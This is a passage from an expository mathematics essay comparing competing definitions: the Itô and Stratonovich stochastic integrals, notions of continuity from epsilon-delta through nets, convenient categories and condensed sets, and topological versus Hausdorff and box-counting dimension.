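Itô's rule keeps the *martingale* property. A martingale is a process whose expected future value, given everything known so far, is its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. In Itô's sums, the gambler fixes the stake W_j before the next change, and that change has mean zero whatever came earlier. The expected total is therefore zero, which agrees with the formula because W(T)² has mean T. Under Stratonovich's rule, the stake already reflects part of the change it multiplies, so the expected total is T/2.

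No third definition of the stochastic integral could keep both the ordinary chain rule and the martingale property. The chain rule makes ∫ W dW equal to W(T)²/2, which has mean T/2, but the martingale property requires a mean of zero.

In equations that scientists use, the choice between Itô and Stratonovich can determine whether a population grows or dies out. Suppose a population X follows dX = rX dt + σX dW, where r = 0.1 is the average growth rate and σ is the strength of the noise, with σ² = 0.4. On Stratonovich's reading, the solution is X(0) e^(rt + σW), which in the long run grows like e^(0.1t). On Itô's reading, it is X(0) e^((r − σ²/2)t + σW), which in the long run decays like e^(−0.1t).

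But an equation in either calculus can always be translated into the other. An equation dX = a(X) dt + b(X) dW in Stratonovich's sense has the same solutions as the Itô equation with ½b(X)b′(X) added to the drift a(X). In the example this adds 0.2X, so Stratonovich's equation with r = 0.1 is equivalent to Itô's with r = 0.3. Physicists routinely make this conversion. *Controlled Zeno-Induced Localization of Free Fermions in a Quasiperiodic Chain* (2026), for example, converts a Stratonovich equation to Itô form, which adds a drift term. Neither calculus can therefore describe anything that the other can't, and the disagreement is about what an equation means when its author hasn't specified the rule.

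### Which rule does a circuit follow?

This question caused a controversy in physics that, according to Mannella and McClintock (2012), ran mainly from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. Eugene Wong and Moshe Zakai had already given one theoretical answer for real noise, which has a nonzero correlation time τ, the time over which its fluctuations persist. They proved that if one replaces Brownian motion in an equation with smooth approximations and lets τ go to zero, the solutions tend to those of the Stratonovich equation. This is plausible because the ordinary chain rule holds at every stage before the limit.

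An early experiment was consistent with the theorem. Smythe, Moss and colleagues (1983), in *Ito versus Stratonovich revisited*, measured an electronic circuit and found that it matched Stratonovich's predictions. They also ran a digital simulation using an algorithm consistent with Itô's calculus, and it matched Itô's predictions. The simulation is weak evidence about nature because the programmer had chosen the rule. The circuit result is better evidence, but only for that circuit under those conditions.

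In *Stratonovich-to-Itô transition in noisy systems with multiplicative feedback*, Pesce, McDaniel and colleagues (2013) showed how much the conditions matter. They applied a noisy voltage to a circuit with a 1 kΩ resistor and a 100 nF capacitor, and recorded the voltage y across the capacitor. Without the driving noise, y relaxes towards zero over about 100 microseconds, far longer than the noise's correlation time of at most 1.1 microseconds. Without feedback, the strength of the noise doesn't depend on y, so Itô and Stratonovich give the same prediction, and the average voltage went to zero as expected.

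Then they added feedback by multiplying the noise by a function F(y), which rose from 0.2 to 1 volt as y went from −80 to 160 millivolts and was flat outside that range. With this feedback, the average voltage should still relax to zero under Itô's rule, but under Stratonovich's there should be an extra upward drift. That drift equals half the slope of the diffusion S(y), which measures how strongly y fluctuates at each voltage. To compare the rules, the team estimated α, the ratio of the extra drift to that slope. This α is also the position of the tag in each time step, 0 for Itô and 0.5 for Stratonovich.

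With τ = 1.1 microseconds, averages over 1,000 runs from each of several starting voltages settled at about 50 millivolts instead of zero, and the extra drift matched α = 0.5, the Stratonovich value, well. When the team shortened τ to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 microseconds, the equilibrium moved back towards zero and α fell towards 0, the Itô value. From Wong and Zakai's theorem alone, one would expect the fit to Stratonovich to improve as τ got shorter.

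The cause was a delay of 0.4 microseconds in the feedback. If feedback is instantaneous, an upward burst of noise raises y, which raises F(y), which amplifies the rest of the same burst. That is where the upward drift comes from. If the burst is over before the feedback responds, F(y) is unrelated to the noise that it multiplies, just as in Itô's sums. Pesce and colleagues derived a formula for α in terms of the delay δ:

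α = 0.5 / (1 + δ/τ)

They checked it with a second series of measurements, keeping τ at 0.4 microseconds and lengthening the delay from 0.9 to 5.4 microseconds, and found good agreement. The formula gives about 0.37 for the longest correlation time in the first series and 0.10 for the shortest, so their description of a change from 0.5 to 0 is somewhat rounded. The circuit passes through a range of values between those of the Stratonovich and Itô rules.

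The experiment measured the drift, which depends on fast processes that the simplified equation leaves out. It doesn't show that nature has a preferred definition of the integral, because, as Pesce and colleagues note, one could keep Itô's convention throughout and change the drift term as α changes. Kupferman, Pavliotis and Stuart reached a similar conclusion mathematically for particles with mass in *Itô versus Stratonovich white-noise limits for systems with inertia*. The limit is Itô's when the particle's relaxation time is longer than the noise's correlation time, Stratonovich's when it is shorter, and neither when the two are comparable.

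The intended application determines which of these integrals to use. Economists and biologists typically use Itô's rule because it doesn't use future values; a trader, for example, has to fix a holding before the price moves. Stratonovich's rule suits physical noise that is smooth on a fine enough scale, if the system responds quickly. Sometimes a more detailed model removes the need to choose. In *Itô, Stratonovich, and zoom-in schemes in stochastic inflation* (2024), a paper on the early universe, the two rules coincide once the equations track the short-wavelength fluctuations explicitly instead of treating them as memoryless noise.

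## Continuity: from functions on the line to general spaces

People often describe a continuous function in one of two ways. They say that small changes in x produce only small changes in f(x), or that the graph has no gaps, so you can draw it without lifting the pencil. Each description leads to an exact definition, but some functions satisfy only one of the two definitions.

Bernard Bolzano in 1817 and Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1821 used the first description. In its modern form, f is continuous at x if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f(y) is within ε of f(x) whenever y is within δ of x. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) stresses that Cauchy's own version was that an infinitely small change in x produces an infinitely small change in f(x). The second description leads to the *intermediate value property*: between any two points a and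 b, f takes every value between f(a) and f(b). Bolzano proved that continuous functions on an interval have this property.

The two definitions agree on functions that only rise or only fall, and on functions made up of finitely many such stretches. A rising function can be discontinuous only by jumping, and a jump skips values. The definitions can disagree when a function oscillates infinitely often. Let f(x) = sin(1/x) for x ≠ 0 and f(0) = 0. Every interval around 0 contains points where f is 1 and points where it is −1, so f is not continuous at 0. But f has the intermediate value property, because it is continuous away from 0 and any interval that includes 0 contains complete waves, on which f takes every value from −1 to 1.

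Now let g(x) = −sin(1/x) for x ≠ 0 and g(0) = 1. This function has the intermediate value property for the same reason. The sum f + g is 1 at 0 and 0 everywhere else, so it never takes the value ½ and lacks the property. But the sum of two continuous functions is always continuous, because if each changes by less than ε/2, their sum changes by less than ε. Every function on the line is the sum of two functions with the intermediate value property, a theorem Adolf Lindenbaum announced in 1927. A theory that admitted all functions with this property and allowed addition would have to admit every function, so it would be trivial in the sense of the first section.

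The intermediate value property is still useful as a theorem. In 1875 Gaston Darboux proved that every derivative has it, even if the derivative is discontinuous. Suppose that F′(a) < c < F′(b), and let h(x) = F(x) − cx. The slope of h is negative at a and positive at b, so h reaches its minimum on [a, b] at a point strictly between them. The slope of h is zero there, so F′ = c. Volterra's derivative from the previous section is discontinuous at every point of the set C, but it still has the property. If the intermediate value property were the definition of continuity, all derivatives would be continuous, and mathematicians would need another word for the ones that are guaranteed to be Riemann integrable.

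The sum of two derivatives F′ and G′ has the intermediate value property, because it is the derivative of F + G. The function f above is a derivative, but g can't be one, because f + g skips values. John Conway's base 13 function isn't a derivative either. It takes every real value on every interval, so it has the intermediate value property without being continuous anywhere.

### A false theorem and its proof

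Cauchy's 1821 textbook, *Cours d'analyse*, contains the theorem that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. The theorem is false as modern readers understand it. The series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … has continuous terms, and its first n terms add up to x^n. On the interval from 0 to 1, x^n tends to 0 for x < 1 and stays at 1 for x = 1, so the sum is discontinuous at x = 1.

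Cauchy's argument splits the sum F into its first n terms, S_n, and the remainder, R_n. If x changes by e, the change in F is

[S_n(x+e) − S_n(x)] + R_n(x+e) − R_n(x)

A large n makes the remainders small, and a small e makes the change in S_n small, so it seems that F can change only a little. Philipp Ludwig von Seidel knew that the theorem could not hold in general, because Dirichlet had shown that Fourier series can converge to functions with jumps. In *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen* (1848), he inferred that the proof must contain a hidden assumption and searched the proof for it.

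The problem is that n and e depend on each other. How small e must be depends on n, but n has to make R_n(x+e) small for a value of e that we haven't chosen yet. The argument still holds if one n works for all small e, but Seidel pointed out that the n required may grow without limit as e approaches 0, even though it is finite for each e, including e = 0. In the example, getting the remainder below 0.01 takes 44 terms at x = 0.9, 459 at x = 0.99 and 4,603 at x = 0.999, but only one at x = 1. Seidel proved that if a convergent series of continuous functions has a sum with a jump, then there are points near the jump where the series converges arbitrarily slowly.

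In modern terms, a series *converges uniformly* if, for every ε > 0, there is one N such that the remainders from the Nth term on are below ε at every point. Cauchy's proof works under this hypothesis. We first choose N so that the remainders are below ε/3 everywhere, then choose δ so that S_N changes by less than ε/3. Seidel had isolated the condition without naming it, but he left open whether arbitrarily slow convergence could occur without a jump in the sum. The partial sums x^n − x^(2n) show that it can, since they tend to 0 at every point from 0 to 1, but for every n they reach ¼ somewhere. Uniform convergence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the sum to be continuous.

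Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853 and required the series to converge "always". Historians still disagree about what this added, as *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) describes. Many take it to be uniform convergence, but the paper objects that Cauchy's text uses infinitesimals and lacks the alternating quantifiers ("for every ε there is an N") of the usual definition. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) sets out a reading in which the 1853 theorem also requires convergence at infinitesimally shifted points. This rules out the example above, because if n is infinitely large and x = 1 − 1/n, then x^n is about 0.37 instead of infinitely small. The dispute matters more for the history than for the mathematics, because the stronger condition amounts to uniform convergence in modern nonstandard analysis,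 a rigorous theory of infinitesimals.

Uniform convergence was Lakatos's second example of a concept that came from repairing a proof, and it has been useful well beyond that proof. For example, if Riemann-integrable functions converge uniformly on a finite interval, their limit is Riemann-integrable and its integral is the limit of their integrals. Pointwise convergence is not enough, since Dirichlet's function is a pointwise limit of Riemann-integrable functions but is not Riemann-integrable itself.

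### Sequences and neighbourhoods

The definition with ε and δ uses distances, so it carries over directly to any *metric space*, a set with a distance between every two points. Many spaces in analysis and geometry have no natural distance. A *topological space* is defined without distances, by specifying which of its subsets count as open. The empty set and the whole space must be open, and so must any union or finite intersection of open sets. A *neighbourhood* of a point x is a set that contains an open set containing x.

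Continuity can be generalized to these spaces in two ways. A function f is *topologically continuous* at x if, for every neighbourhood V of f(x), f maps some neighbourhood of x into V. It is *sequentially continuous* at x if f(x_n) tends to f(x) whenever x_n tends to x. A sequence tends to a point if every neighbourhood of that point contains all but finitely many of the sequence's terms.

Topological continuity always implies sequential continuity. On a metric space the converse also holds. If f is not topologically continuous at x, then f(x) has a neighbourhood V such that every ball around x contains a point that f sends outside V. Picking such a point x_n from the ball of radius 1/n, for each n, gives a sequence that tends to x. But f(x_n) is never in V, so f isn't sequentially continuous at x either. The proof needs a countable list of balls that eventually fit inside every neighbourhood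 of x, and a point in a general topological space may not have such a list of neighbourhoods.

The *co-countable topology* on the real line is an example. Its open sets are the empty set and every set that leaves out only countably many points. If x_n tends to x in this topology, then removing every x_n different from x from the line leaves a neighbourhood of x. This neighbourhood contains all but finitely many of the x_n, and these must equal x, so only eventually constant sequences converge. Every function preserves their limits, so every function from this space to any other is sequentially continuous.

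Every function from the co-countable line to the ordinary line is sequentially continuous, but only the constant functions are topologically continuous. Each non-empty open set in the co-countable line omits only countably many points, and two countable sets can't cover the line, so any two non-empty open sets overlap. If a topologically continuous function f took two different values, we could put non-overlapping open intervals around them. The points that f sends into each interval would then form two non-empty open sets that don't overlap, which is impossible.

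### Nets and filters

Despite this example, limits can serve as the basis for continuity if we use the more general notion of limit that E. H. Moore and H. L. Smith published in 1922. Their notion replaces sequences, which have a point for each whole number, with *nets*, which have a point for each member of an index set. The index set may be uncountable and need not be arranged in a single line. The only requirement on its ordering is that for any two indices, some index is at least as late as both. A net tends to x if every neighbourhood of x contains all the net's points from some index onwards.

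A function is topologically continuous exactly when it preserves the limits of nets. The proof is the one for metric spaces, except that the points are indexed by neighbourhoods instead of natural numbers, with smaller neighbourhoods counting as later. On the co-countable line, for instance, every neighbourhood U of 0 contains points at a distance of at least 1 from 0, since it leaves out only countably many points. Choosing one such point x_U for each U gives a net that tends to 0 in the co-countable topology but not in the ordinary one, so the identity map from the co-countable line to the ordinary line is not continuous.

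Henri Cartan's *filters*, from 1937, serve the same purpose without indices. A filter is a non-empty family of non-empty sets that contains the intersection of any two of its members and every superset of a member. It tends to x if it contains every neighbourhood of x. Each sequence gives a filter, which consists of the sets that contain all but finitely many of the sequence's terms. The neighbourhoods of a point also form a filter, but there may be no sequence that gives it.

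Nets and filters preserve the theorem that continuity means preserving limits, but some theorems about sequences, such as dominated convergence, fail for nets. For each finite set A of points in [0, 1], let f_A be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and order these sets by inclusion. This net converges to 1 at every point. Its functions all lie between 0 and 1 and have integral 0, but the limit has integral 1. So the Lebesgue integral on the space of measurable functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], with the topology of pointwise convergence, is sequentially continuous but not topologically continuous. Analysts use the sequential property here. Topological continuity became the general definition, but this example favors sequential continuity and is much more natural than the co-countable line.

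### Choosing the spaces together

These comparisons held the spaces fixed and varied which functions counted as continuous. Algebraic topologists later judged definitions by which constructions the whole collection of spaces allows. They often treat a function f(x, y) as a function that assigns to each x the function y ↦ f(x, y). A continuous deformation of one map into another, for example, becomes a path through a space of maps. This requires a topology on the set C(Y, Z) of continuous maps from Y to Z such that continuous maps from X × Y to Z correspond exactly to continuous maps from X to C(Y, Z). A collection of spaces that has products and always allows this is *cartesian closed*. The collection of all topological spaces is not cartesian closed, and Baez and Hoffnung (2008), in *Convenient Categories of Smooth Spaces*, trace the topologists' dissatisfaction with it to this fact.

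nLab's *convenient category of topological spaces* gives a proof with the rational numbers, ℚ, as Y. For Z it takes the Sierpiński space, which has two points, 0 and 1, of which only {1} is an open set. A continuous map into this space amounts to a choice of open set, the points that go to 1, so C(Y, Z) is the collection of open subsets of ℚ. Suppose that it had a suitable topology. Then the set of pairs (U, q) with q in U would be open. Since it contains (ℚ, 0), there would be an open family 𝒱 containing ℚ, and an open set P containing 0, such that every U in 𝒱 contains all of P. Choose an irrational number α inside an interval whose rational points all lie in P, and let U_t be the set of rationals at a distance of more than t from α. The pairs (t, q) with q in U_t form an open set, so U_t should vary continuously with t ≥ 0. Since U_0 = ℚ is in 𝒱, U_t would be in 𝒱 for small positive t.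 But then U_t would contain P, which has points closer to α than t.

Norman Steenrod's *A convenient category of topological spaces* (1967) popularized the remedy of working with fewer spaces. In an nLab forum discussion that Trimble (2010) started, another contributor pointed out that Steenrod lists abstract requirements before presenting the spaces that meet them. According to nLab, Ronald Brown had already proved the main result in 1961 and suggested in 1963 that these spaces may be "adequate and convenient for all purposes of topology".

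These spaces are the compactly generated Hausdorff spaces. A space is *Hausdorff* if any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. It is *compact* if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. A Hausdorff space is *compactly generated* if a subset is closed (has an open complement) whenever its intersection with every compact subset is closed. All metric spaces qualify. Any other Hausdorff space becomes compactly generated when the missing closed sets are added.

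Steenrod's choice changes the meaning of a product. The ordinary product of two compactly generated spaces may not be compactly generated, and converting it into a compactly generated space adds open sets. An open set around (ℚ, 0) then no longer has to contain all pairs from some 𝒱 and P, which the proof above needed. The change can be an improvement. Topologists build many spaces by gluing together discs of increasing dimension. According to nLab, the ordinary product of two such spaces, called CW complexes, may not be a CW complex, but the compactly generated product always is.

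Other losses are harder to present as gains. *Topics in Topology and Homotopy Theory* (2020) gives the product of uncountably many copies of the real line as an example of a space that isn't compactly generated, and shows that a subspace of a compactly generated space may not be compactly generated. The Hausdorff condition proved stricter than necessary. *Global homotopy theory* (2018) quotes Steenrod as requiring it to ensure that compact subsets are closed, and describes how topologists have since replaced it with a weaker condition that serves the same purpose.

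More than one collection of spaces meets Steenrod's requirements. The *sequential spaces*, in which a set is closed if it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences, are also cartesian closed. On these spaces, sequential and topological continuity agree again. *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) places them in a chain of four cartesian closed collections, each containing the one before. The smaller collections inherit their products and function spaces from the larger ones, so any two collections give the same results for the spaces they share. One can also keep all topological spaces and change only the product, but in *Monoidal closed, cartesian closed and convenient categories of topological spaces*, Booth and Tillotson (1980) found four distinct ways to do that.

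Baez and Hoffnung favour a similar tradeoff in differential geometry, where the usual objects are smooth manifolds, which look like Euclidean space close up. They study two larger collections of spaces that are cartesian closed and keep the same smooth maps between manifolds. Some of the new spaces are locally as irregular as the Cantor set, so the detailed theorems about manifolds don't extend to them. Baez and Hoffnung advise using the larger collections for general constructions and manifolds for theorems that need good local structure.

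### Condensed sets

Combining topology with algebra causes a problem that Steenrod's compactly generated spaces don't solve. An abelian group is a set with an addition that behaves like that of the integers, and a topological abelian group also has a topology in which addition and negation are continuous. For example, the real line can be given the *discrete* topology, in which every set is open. The map from this line to the ordinary one that sends each number to itself is continuous, respects addition and pairs the points one to one. But it isn't an isomorphism, because its inverse isn't continuous. Both lines are metric spaces and therefore compactly generated, so restricting to compactly generated spaces doesn't rule out the example.

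For ordinary abelian groups, two groups measure how far a map is from being an isomorphism. The *kernel* consists of everything the map sends to 0, and the *cokernel* is what remains of the target when we treat everything the map reaches as 0. If both are trivial, the map is an isomorphism. An *abelian category* is a collection of objects and maps in which this and the other basic rules about kernels and cokernels hold, and much of modern algebra relies on these rules. Topological abelian groups don't form an abelian category, because the map between the two lines has trivial kernel and cokernel but isn't an isomorphism. Peter Scholze (2026) argues in *Lectures on Condensed Mathematics* that the example isn't pathological, since any reasonable theory should include both lines and the map between them. For the rules to hold, the theory needs a new object to serve as the kernel or cokernel.

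The condensed sets of Dustin Clausen and Scholze offer a way to generalize continuity. A sequence with its limit is a continuous map from the space {1, 2, 3, …, ∞}, in which the whole numbers tend to ∞. Clausen and Scholze (2026), in *Condensed Mathematics and Complex Geometry*, note that such maps aren't enough to test continuity in general, so they allow more test spaces. These are the *profinite sets*, the compact Hausdorff spaces that are limits of finite sets. A *condensed set* X assigns to each profinite set S a set X(S), whose elements we think of as the continuous maps from S to X. Two conditions ensure that these elements behave like maps. First, a map from two separate pieces is a pair of maps, one from each piece. Second, if S′ covers S, a map from S is a map from S′ that takes equal values at points lying over the same point of S.

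A continuous map from S to the discrete line is locally constant. So the cokernel Q of the map from the discrete line to the usual line assigns to S the continuous real functions on S, counting two as equal if their difference is locally constant. If S is a single point, every function on it is constant, so Q(S) is trivial. If S is {1, 2, 3, …, ∞}, Q(S) consists of the convergent real sequences, with eventually constant ones counting as 0. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … is not eventually constant, so Q isn't trivial. Q has only one point but encodes exactly the difference between the two topologies, which no topological space could do because a single point has only one topology.

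Scholze proves that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, with infinite sums and products that behave as well as those of ordinary abelian groups. The condensed maps between compactly generated spaces are exactly the continuous ones, so the extension agrees with the old definition there. One drawback is that there are too many profinite sets to form a set. One can limit their size, but then the theory depends on the limit. The official definition avoids this dependence, but it excludes every space with a point that isn't closed, such as the Sierpiński space.

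Condensed sets also treat the co-countable line differently than topology does. Its compact subsets are all finite, so a continuous map from a profinite set to it is locally constant, just as for the discrete line. The two lines therefore become the same condensed set, and every function out of the co-countable line counts as a map. Sequential continuity gives the same result, which counted as triviality when the aim was to respect the given open sets. Clausen and Scholze gave up the distinction between the two lines for a better algebra, and their results so far are a strong argument for the trade. They reprove several central theorems about compact complex manifolds by largely algebraic methods, and they obtain versions of at least three that also hold without compactness.

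## Dimension: topological, inductive and fractal

Before the 1870s, mathematicians usually took the dimension of a figure to be the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it: one for a line, two for a square, three for a solid. In 1874 Georg Cantor asked Richard Dedekind whether the points of a square could be matched one to one with those of a line segment. Cantor found such a match in June 1877, though a friend in Berlin had called the question absurd on the grounds that two independent variables obviously can't be reduced to one. Johnson's *The Problem of the Invariance of Dimension* centers its history on Cantor and Dedekind's letters.

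Cantor's first attempt interlaced decimals, sending the point with coordinates x = 0.x₁x₂x₃… and y = 0.y₁y₂y₃… to the number 0.x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃y₃… on the segment. Dedekind found a gap within two days. Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.3000… and 0.2999…, so Cantor had to exclude the forms that end in zeros. But then the number 0.478310507090…, where every second digit from the sixth on is zero, would have to come from x = 0.481579… and y = 0.73000…. That form of y is excluded, so no point in the square maps to the number. Cantor replied with a longer proof that uses continued fractions. Johnson points out that treating each run of zeros and the nonzero digit after it as a single digit is an easier repair.

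Cantor first concluded that the number of coordinates can't distinguish a square from a segment. Dedekind replied that earlier geometers had tacitly assumed that coordinates vary continuously, and he conjectured that any one-to-one match between figures of different dimensions must be discontinuous. The interlacing match is discontinuous because it sends 0.5, written as 0.4999…, to the point (0.5, 1), but sends numbers slightly above 0.5 to points near (0.5, 0).

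Continuity without the one-to-one condition doesn't preserve dimension either. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano published a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved in 1915 that every such curve passes through some point at least three times.

A *homeomorphism* is a one-to-one match that is continuous in both directions. In 1911 L. E. J. Brouwer proved that n-dimensional and m-dimensional space are never homeomorphic if n and m differ. For a line and a plane this is easy to prove, because removing one point splits the line in two but leaves the plane connected. In higher dimensions, removing a point never splits the space, so Brouwer had to invent new methods.

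University of Mississippi's *Dimension of a Space* requires any notion of dimension to give homeomorphic spaces the same dimension and to give n-dimensional Euclidean space dimension n. Brouwer's theorem shows that these two conditions are compatible, but they barely constrain the dimension of other spaces. For example, a function that assigns n to every space homeomorphic to n-dimensional Euclidean space, and 0 to every other space, would satisfy both.

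### Three topological definitions

Henri Poincaré observed in 1912 that surfaces separate solids, lines separate surfaces and points separate lines, so one could define each dimension from the one below it. Pavel Urysohn (1922) and Karl Menger (1923) independently made this definition precise. The *boundary* of an open set U consists of the points outside U whose neighbourhoods all contain points of U. The empty space has *small inductive dimension* −1. A space has small inductive dimension at most n if every neighbourhood of every point contains an open set that includes the point and has a boundary of dimension at most n − 1. The dimension of the space is the smallest such n.

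Every point on a line segment lies in arbitrarily short open intervals whose boundaries have at most two points. A set of one or two points has dimension 0, because each point is an open subset with empty boundary. So the segment has dimension at most 1. If it had dimension 0, some short open set around a point would have an empty boundary. This set and its complement would then split the segment into two non-empty open sets, which is impossible because the segment is connected. The rational numbers have dimension 0, because an interval with irrational ends has no boundary points among the rationals.

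The *large inductive dimension* replaces the point with a closed set A. It is at most n if, for every closed set A and every open set U containing A, some open set inside U contains A and has a boundary of large inductive dimension at most n − 1. In the segment, A is compact, so finitely many short intervals inside U cover it. Their union has a finite boundary, which has dimension 0, and connectedness again rules out a dimension below 1. Brouwer published a similar definition in 1913, but it used a weaker notion of separation and gives different dimensions for some compact spaces. He later blamed the difference on a clerical error, an explanation Engelking finds unconvincing in *Dimension Theory* (1978).

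*Covering dimension* comes from an observation Henri Lebesgue made in 1911. In a wall of staggered bricks, at most three bricks meet at any point, and no way of cutting a square into small enough pieces reduces this number to two. A collection of open sets that covers a space, called an open cover, *refines* another if each of its sets lies inside a set of the other. A space has covering dimension at most n if every finite open cover has a finite open refinement in which no point lies in more than n + 1 sets.

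For the segment [0, 1], we can refine any open cover to a chain of short intervals in which only neighbours overlap. No point then lies in more than two intervals, so the dimension is at most 1. It isn't 0, because the cover by [0, 2/3) and (1/3, 1] has no refinement without overlaps. In such a refinement, the set containing 0 could not also contain 1, so that set and the union of the others would split the segment into two disjoint non-empty open pieces, which is impossible because the segment is connected.

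The three definitions agree on all *separable* metric spaces, those with a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. This includes every subset of n-dimensional space. All three give n-dimensional space itself the value n. Proving that the value is at least n is hard, and must be, because Brouwer's theorem follows immediately.

### Roy's space

Miroslav Katětov and Kiiti Morita independently proved in the 1950s that the large inductive and covering dimensions agree on every metric space, even those that are not separable. The small inductive dimension is never larger than the other two, and for about a decade nobody knew whether it could be smaller. Roy (1962), in *Failure of equivalence of dimension concepts for metric spaces*, gave a metric space whose small inductive dimension is 0 and other two dimensions are 1.

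The proof that the definitions agree for separable metric spaces of dimension 0 shows what goes wrong without separability. Let A and B be closed sets that don't overlap. If the small inductive dimension is 0, every point has a neighbourhood that is both open and closed and misses A or misses B. In a separable metric space, countably many of these neighbourhoods, W₁, W₂, …, cover everything. From each W we remove the earlier ones. What remains is open because we removed only finitely many closed sets. The union of the remainders that meet A is an open and closed set that contains A and misses B, so the large inductive dimension is also 0. In a metric space that isn't separable, the cover may need uncountably many sets, and removing infinitely many closed sets can leave a set that isn't open. Sequential continuity failed in the previous section for a similar reason, when a point had too many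 neighbourhoods for a countable list.

Roy's space therefore contains two disjoint closed sets that can't be separated by a set that is both open and closed, although such a set can separate any point from any closed set that doesn't contain it. Later examples are more extreme. Kulesza's *On metrizable spaces in dimension theory* (2001) describes a space found by Stanisław Mrówka. Under a set-theoretic assumption beyond the usual axioms, the product of n copies of this space has small inductive dimension 0 and covering dimension n.

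Every metric space has a *completion* (a larger space that supplies the missing limits) with the same covering dimension. Under the same assumption, Kulesza's simplified version also shows that this useful theorem fails for the small inductive dimension. Kulesza constructs a space of small inductive dimension 0 whose every completion contains a copy of the unit interval, and so has dimension at least 1.

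According to Engelking, to progress beyond separable spaces, people had to realize that there were three theories of dimension and decide which was the proper one. The small inductive dimension had been the favourite because it is intuitive and leads quickly to an elegant theory. Engelking now considers it practically unimportant outside separable metric spaces.

Metric spaces give no reason to prefer covering dimension to large inductive dimension, but compact Hausdorff spaces do. Engelking reports a compact Hausdorff space of large inductive dimension 2 that is the union of two closed subsets of large inductive dimension 1. This can't happen with covering dimension because, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension theory* explains, if a space is the union of countably many closed subsets, at least one of them has the same covering dimension as the whole space. This theorem holds for all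 *normal* spaces, in which any two disjoint closed sets have disjoint neighbourhoods.

### Hausdorff and box-counting dimension

In 1918 Felix Hausdorff generalized dimension in another way, using size instead of separation. Halving the unit of length doubles the measured length of a segment, multiplies the area of a square by four and multiplies the volume of a cube by eight. These factors are 2¹, 2² and 2³. The exponent is the dimension, and it need not be a whole number.

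The *s-dimensional Hausdorff measure* of a set is defined using covers of the set by countably many sets of diameters d₁, d₂, …, all less than δ. Each cover gives a sum d₁^s + d₂^s + …, and the measure is the limit, as δ goes to 0, of the greatest lower bound of these sums. The *Hausdorff dimension* is the greatest lower bound of all s for which the measure is zero. The measure is infinite for every s below this dimension and zero for every s above it.

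*Box-counting dimension* uses boxes of a single size. If covering a bounded set takes N(ε) boxes of side ε, its dimension is the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε goes to 0, when this limit exists.

The standard example is the Cantor set, which is what remains of [0, 1] after removing the open middle third, then the open middle third of each of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. Any two of its points have a gap between them. Cutting at gaps divides the set into small open sets with no boundary, so its topological dimension is 0.

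After n steps, 2^n intervals of length 3^(−n) remain, so one possible sum is 2^n × 3^(−ns) = (2/3^s)^n. This goes to zero when s is greater than log 2/log 3, about 0.631, so the Hausdorff dimension is at most that. To show that it isn't lower, set s = log 2/log 3 and give each of the 2^n intervals a weight of 2^(−n). A covering set whose diameter d is at least 3^(−n−1) but less than 3^(−n) can touch only one of these intervals, because the gaps between them are at least 3^(−n) wide. It therefore covers a weight of at most 2^(−n), which is at most 2d^s because 3^s = 2. The total weight is 1, so the sum of d^s over any cover by small sets is at least ½. Box-counting gives the same dimension, log 2^n / log 3^n = log 2/log 3.

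The two definitions give different dimensions for the rationals in [0, 1]. The covering argument that shows they are a null set also works with d^s in place of length, for every s > 0, so their Hausdorff dimension is 0. Their box-counting dimension is 1, because the rationals come arbitrarily close to every point of the interval, so covering them with boxes of side ε takes about 1/ε boxes, as many as covering the whole interval does.

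Even a convergent sequence together with its limit can have a positive box-counting dimension. In the set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …}, the gap between 1/n and the next point is about 1/n², so roughly the first 1/√ε points need a box each. The rest lie between 0 and about √ε, and about 1/√ε more boxes cover them. N(ε) therefore grows like ε^(−1/2), and the dimension is ½.

### Deformations, unions and products

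Hausdorff dimension doesn't meet Brouwer's condition that homeomorphic spaces have the same dimension. Each point of the Cantor set corresponds to an endless list of left-or-right choices, one for each step of the construction. The set C on which Volterra's function vanishes, from the section on the integral, comes from a similar construction with smaller gaps. Matching points with the same list of choices gives a homeomorphism between the two sets, but C has length ½, so its Hausdorff dimension is 1. If we keep two end pieces at each step, each a fraction r < ½ as long as the piece it comes from, we get another homeomorphic set, with Hausdorff dimension log 2/log(1/r). Hausdorff dimension does stay the same when a deformation changes all distances by at most some fixed factor.

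The Hausdorff dimension of a countable union is the least upper bound of the dimensions of its parts. Topological dimension follows the same rule if the parts are closed, but can break it otherwise. For example, the rationals and the irrationals each have dimension 0, but their union is the real line, which has dimension 1. Box-counting dimension can break the rule even when the parts are single points, since the set {1, 1/2, 1/3, …} has dimension 1/2 although each of its points has dimension 0.

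For separable metric spaces, the topological dimension of a non-empty product can be less than the expected value, the sum of the dimensions of its factors, but never more. Paul Erdős studied the space of all infinite sequences of rational numbers whose squares have a finite sum, with the usual distance, which has dimension 1. Cantor's trick of interlacing two sequences as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … matches the product of two copies of this space with the space itself. This time the match is continuous in both directions, so the product also has dimension 1.

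The sum rule can fail even for compact spaces. In 1930 Lev Pontryagin gave two compact metric spaces of dimension 2 whose product has dimension 3. *Cohomological dimension*, an algebraic relative of dimension, helps to explain how. It depends on a choice of arithmetic, such as counting modulo a prime number, and Engelking notes that for products of locally compact spaces (where every point has a compact neighbourhood) the dimensions modulo a prime do add exactly. In a standard version of Pontryagin's example, one space has dimension 2 modulo 2 but only 1 modulo 3, and the other has dimension 1 modulo 2 and 2 modulo 3, so the product has dimension 3 modulo either prime.

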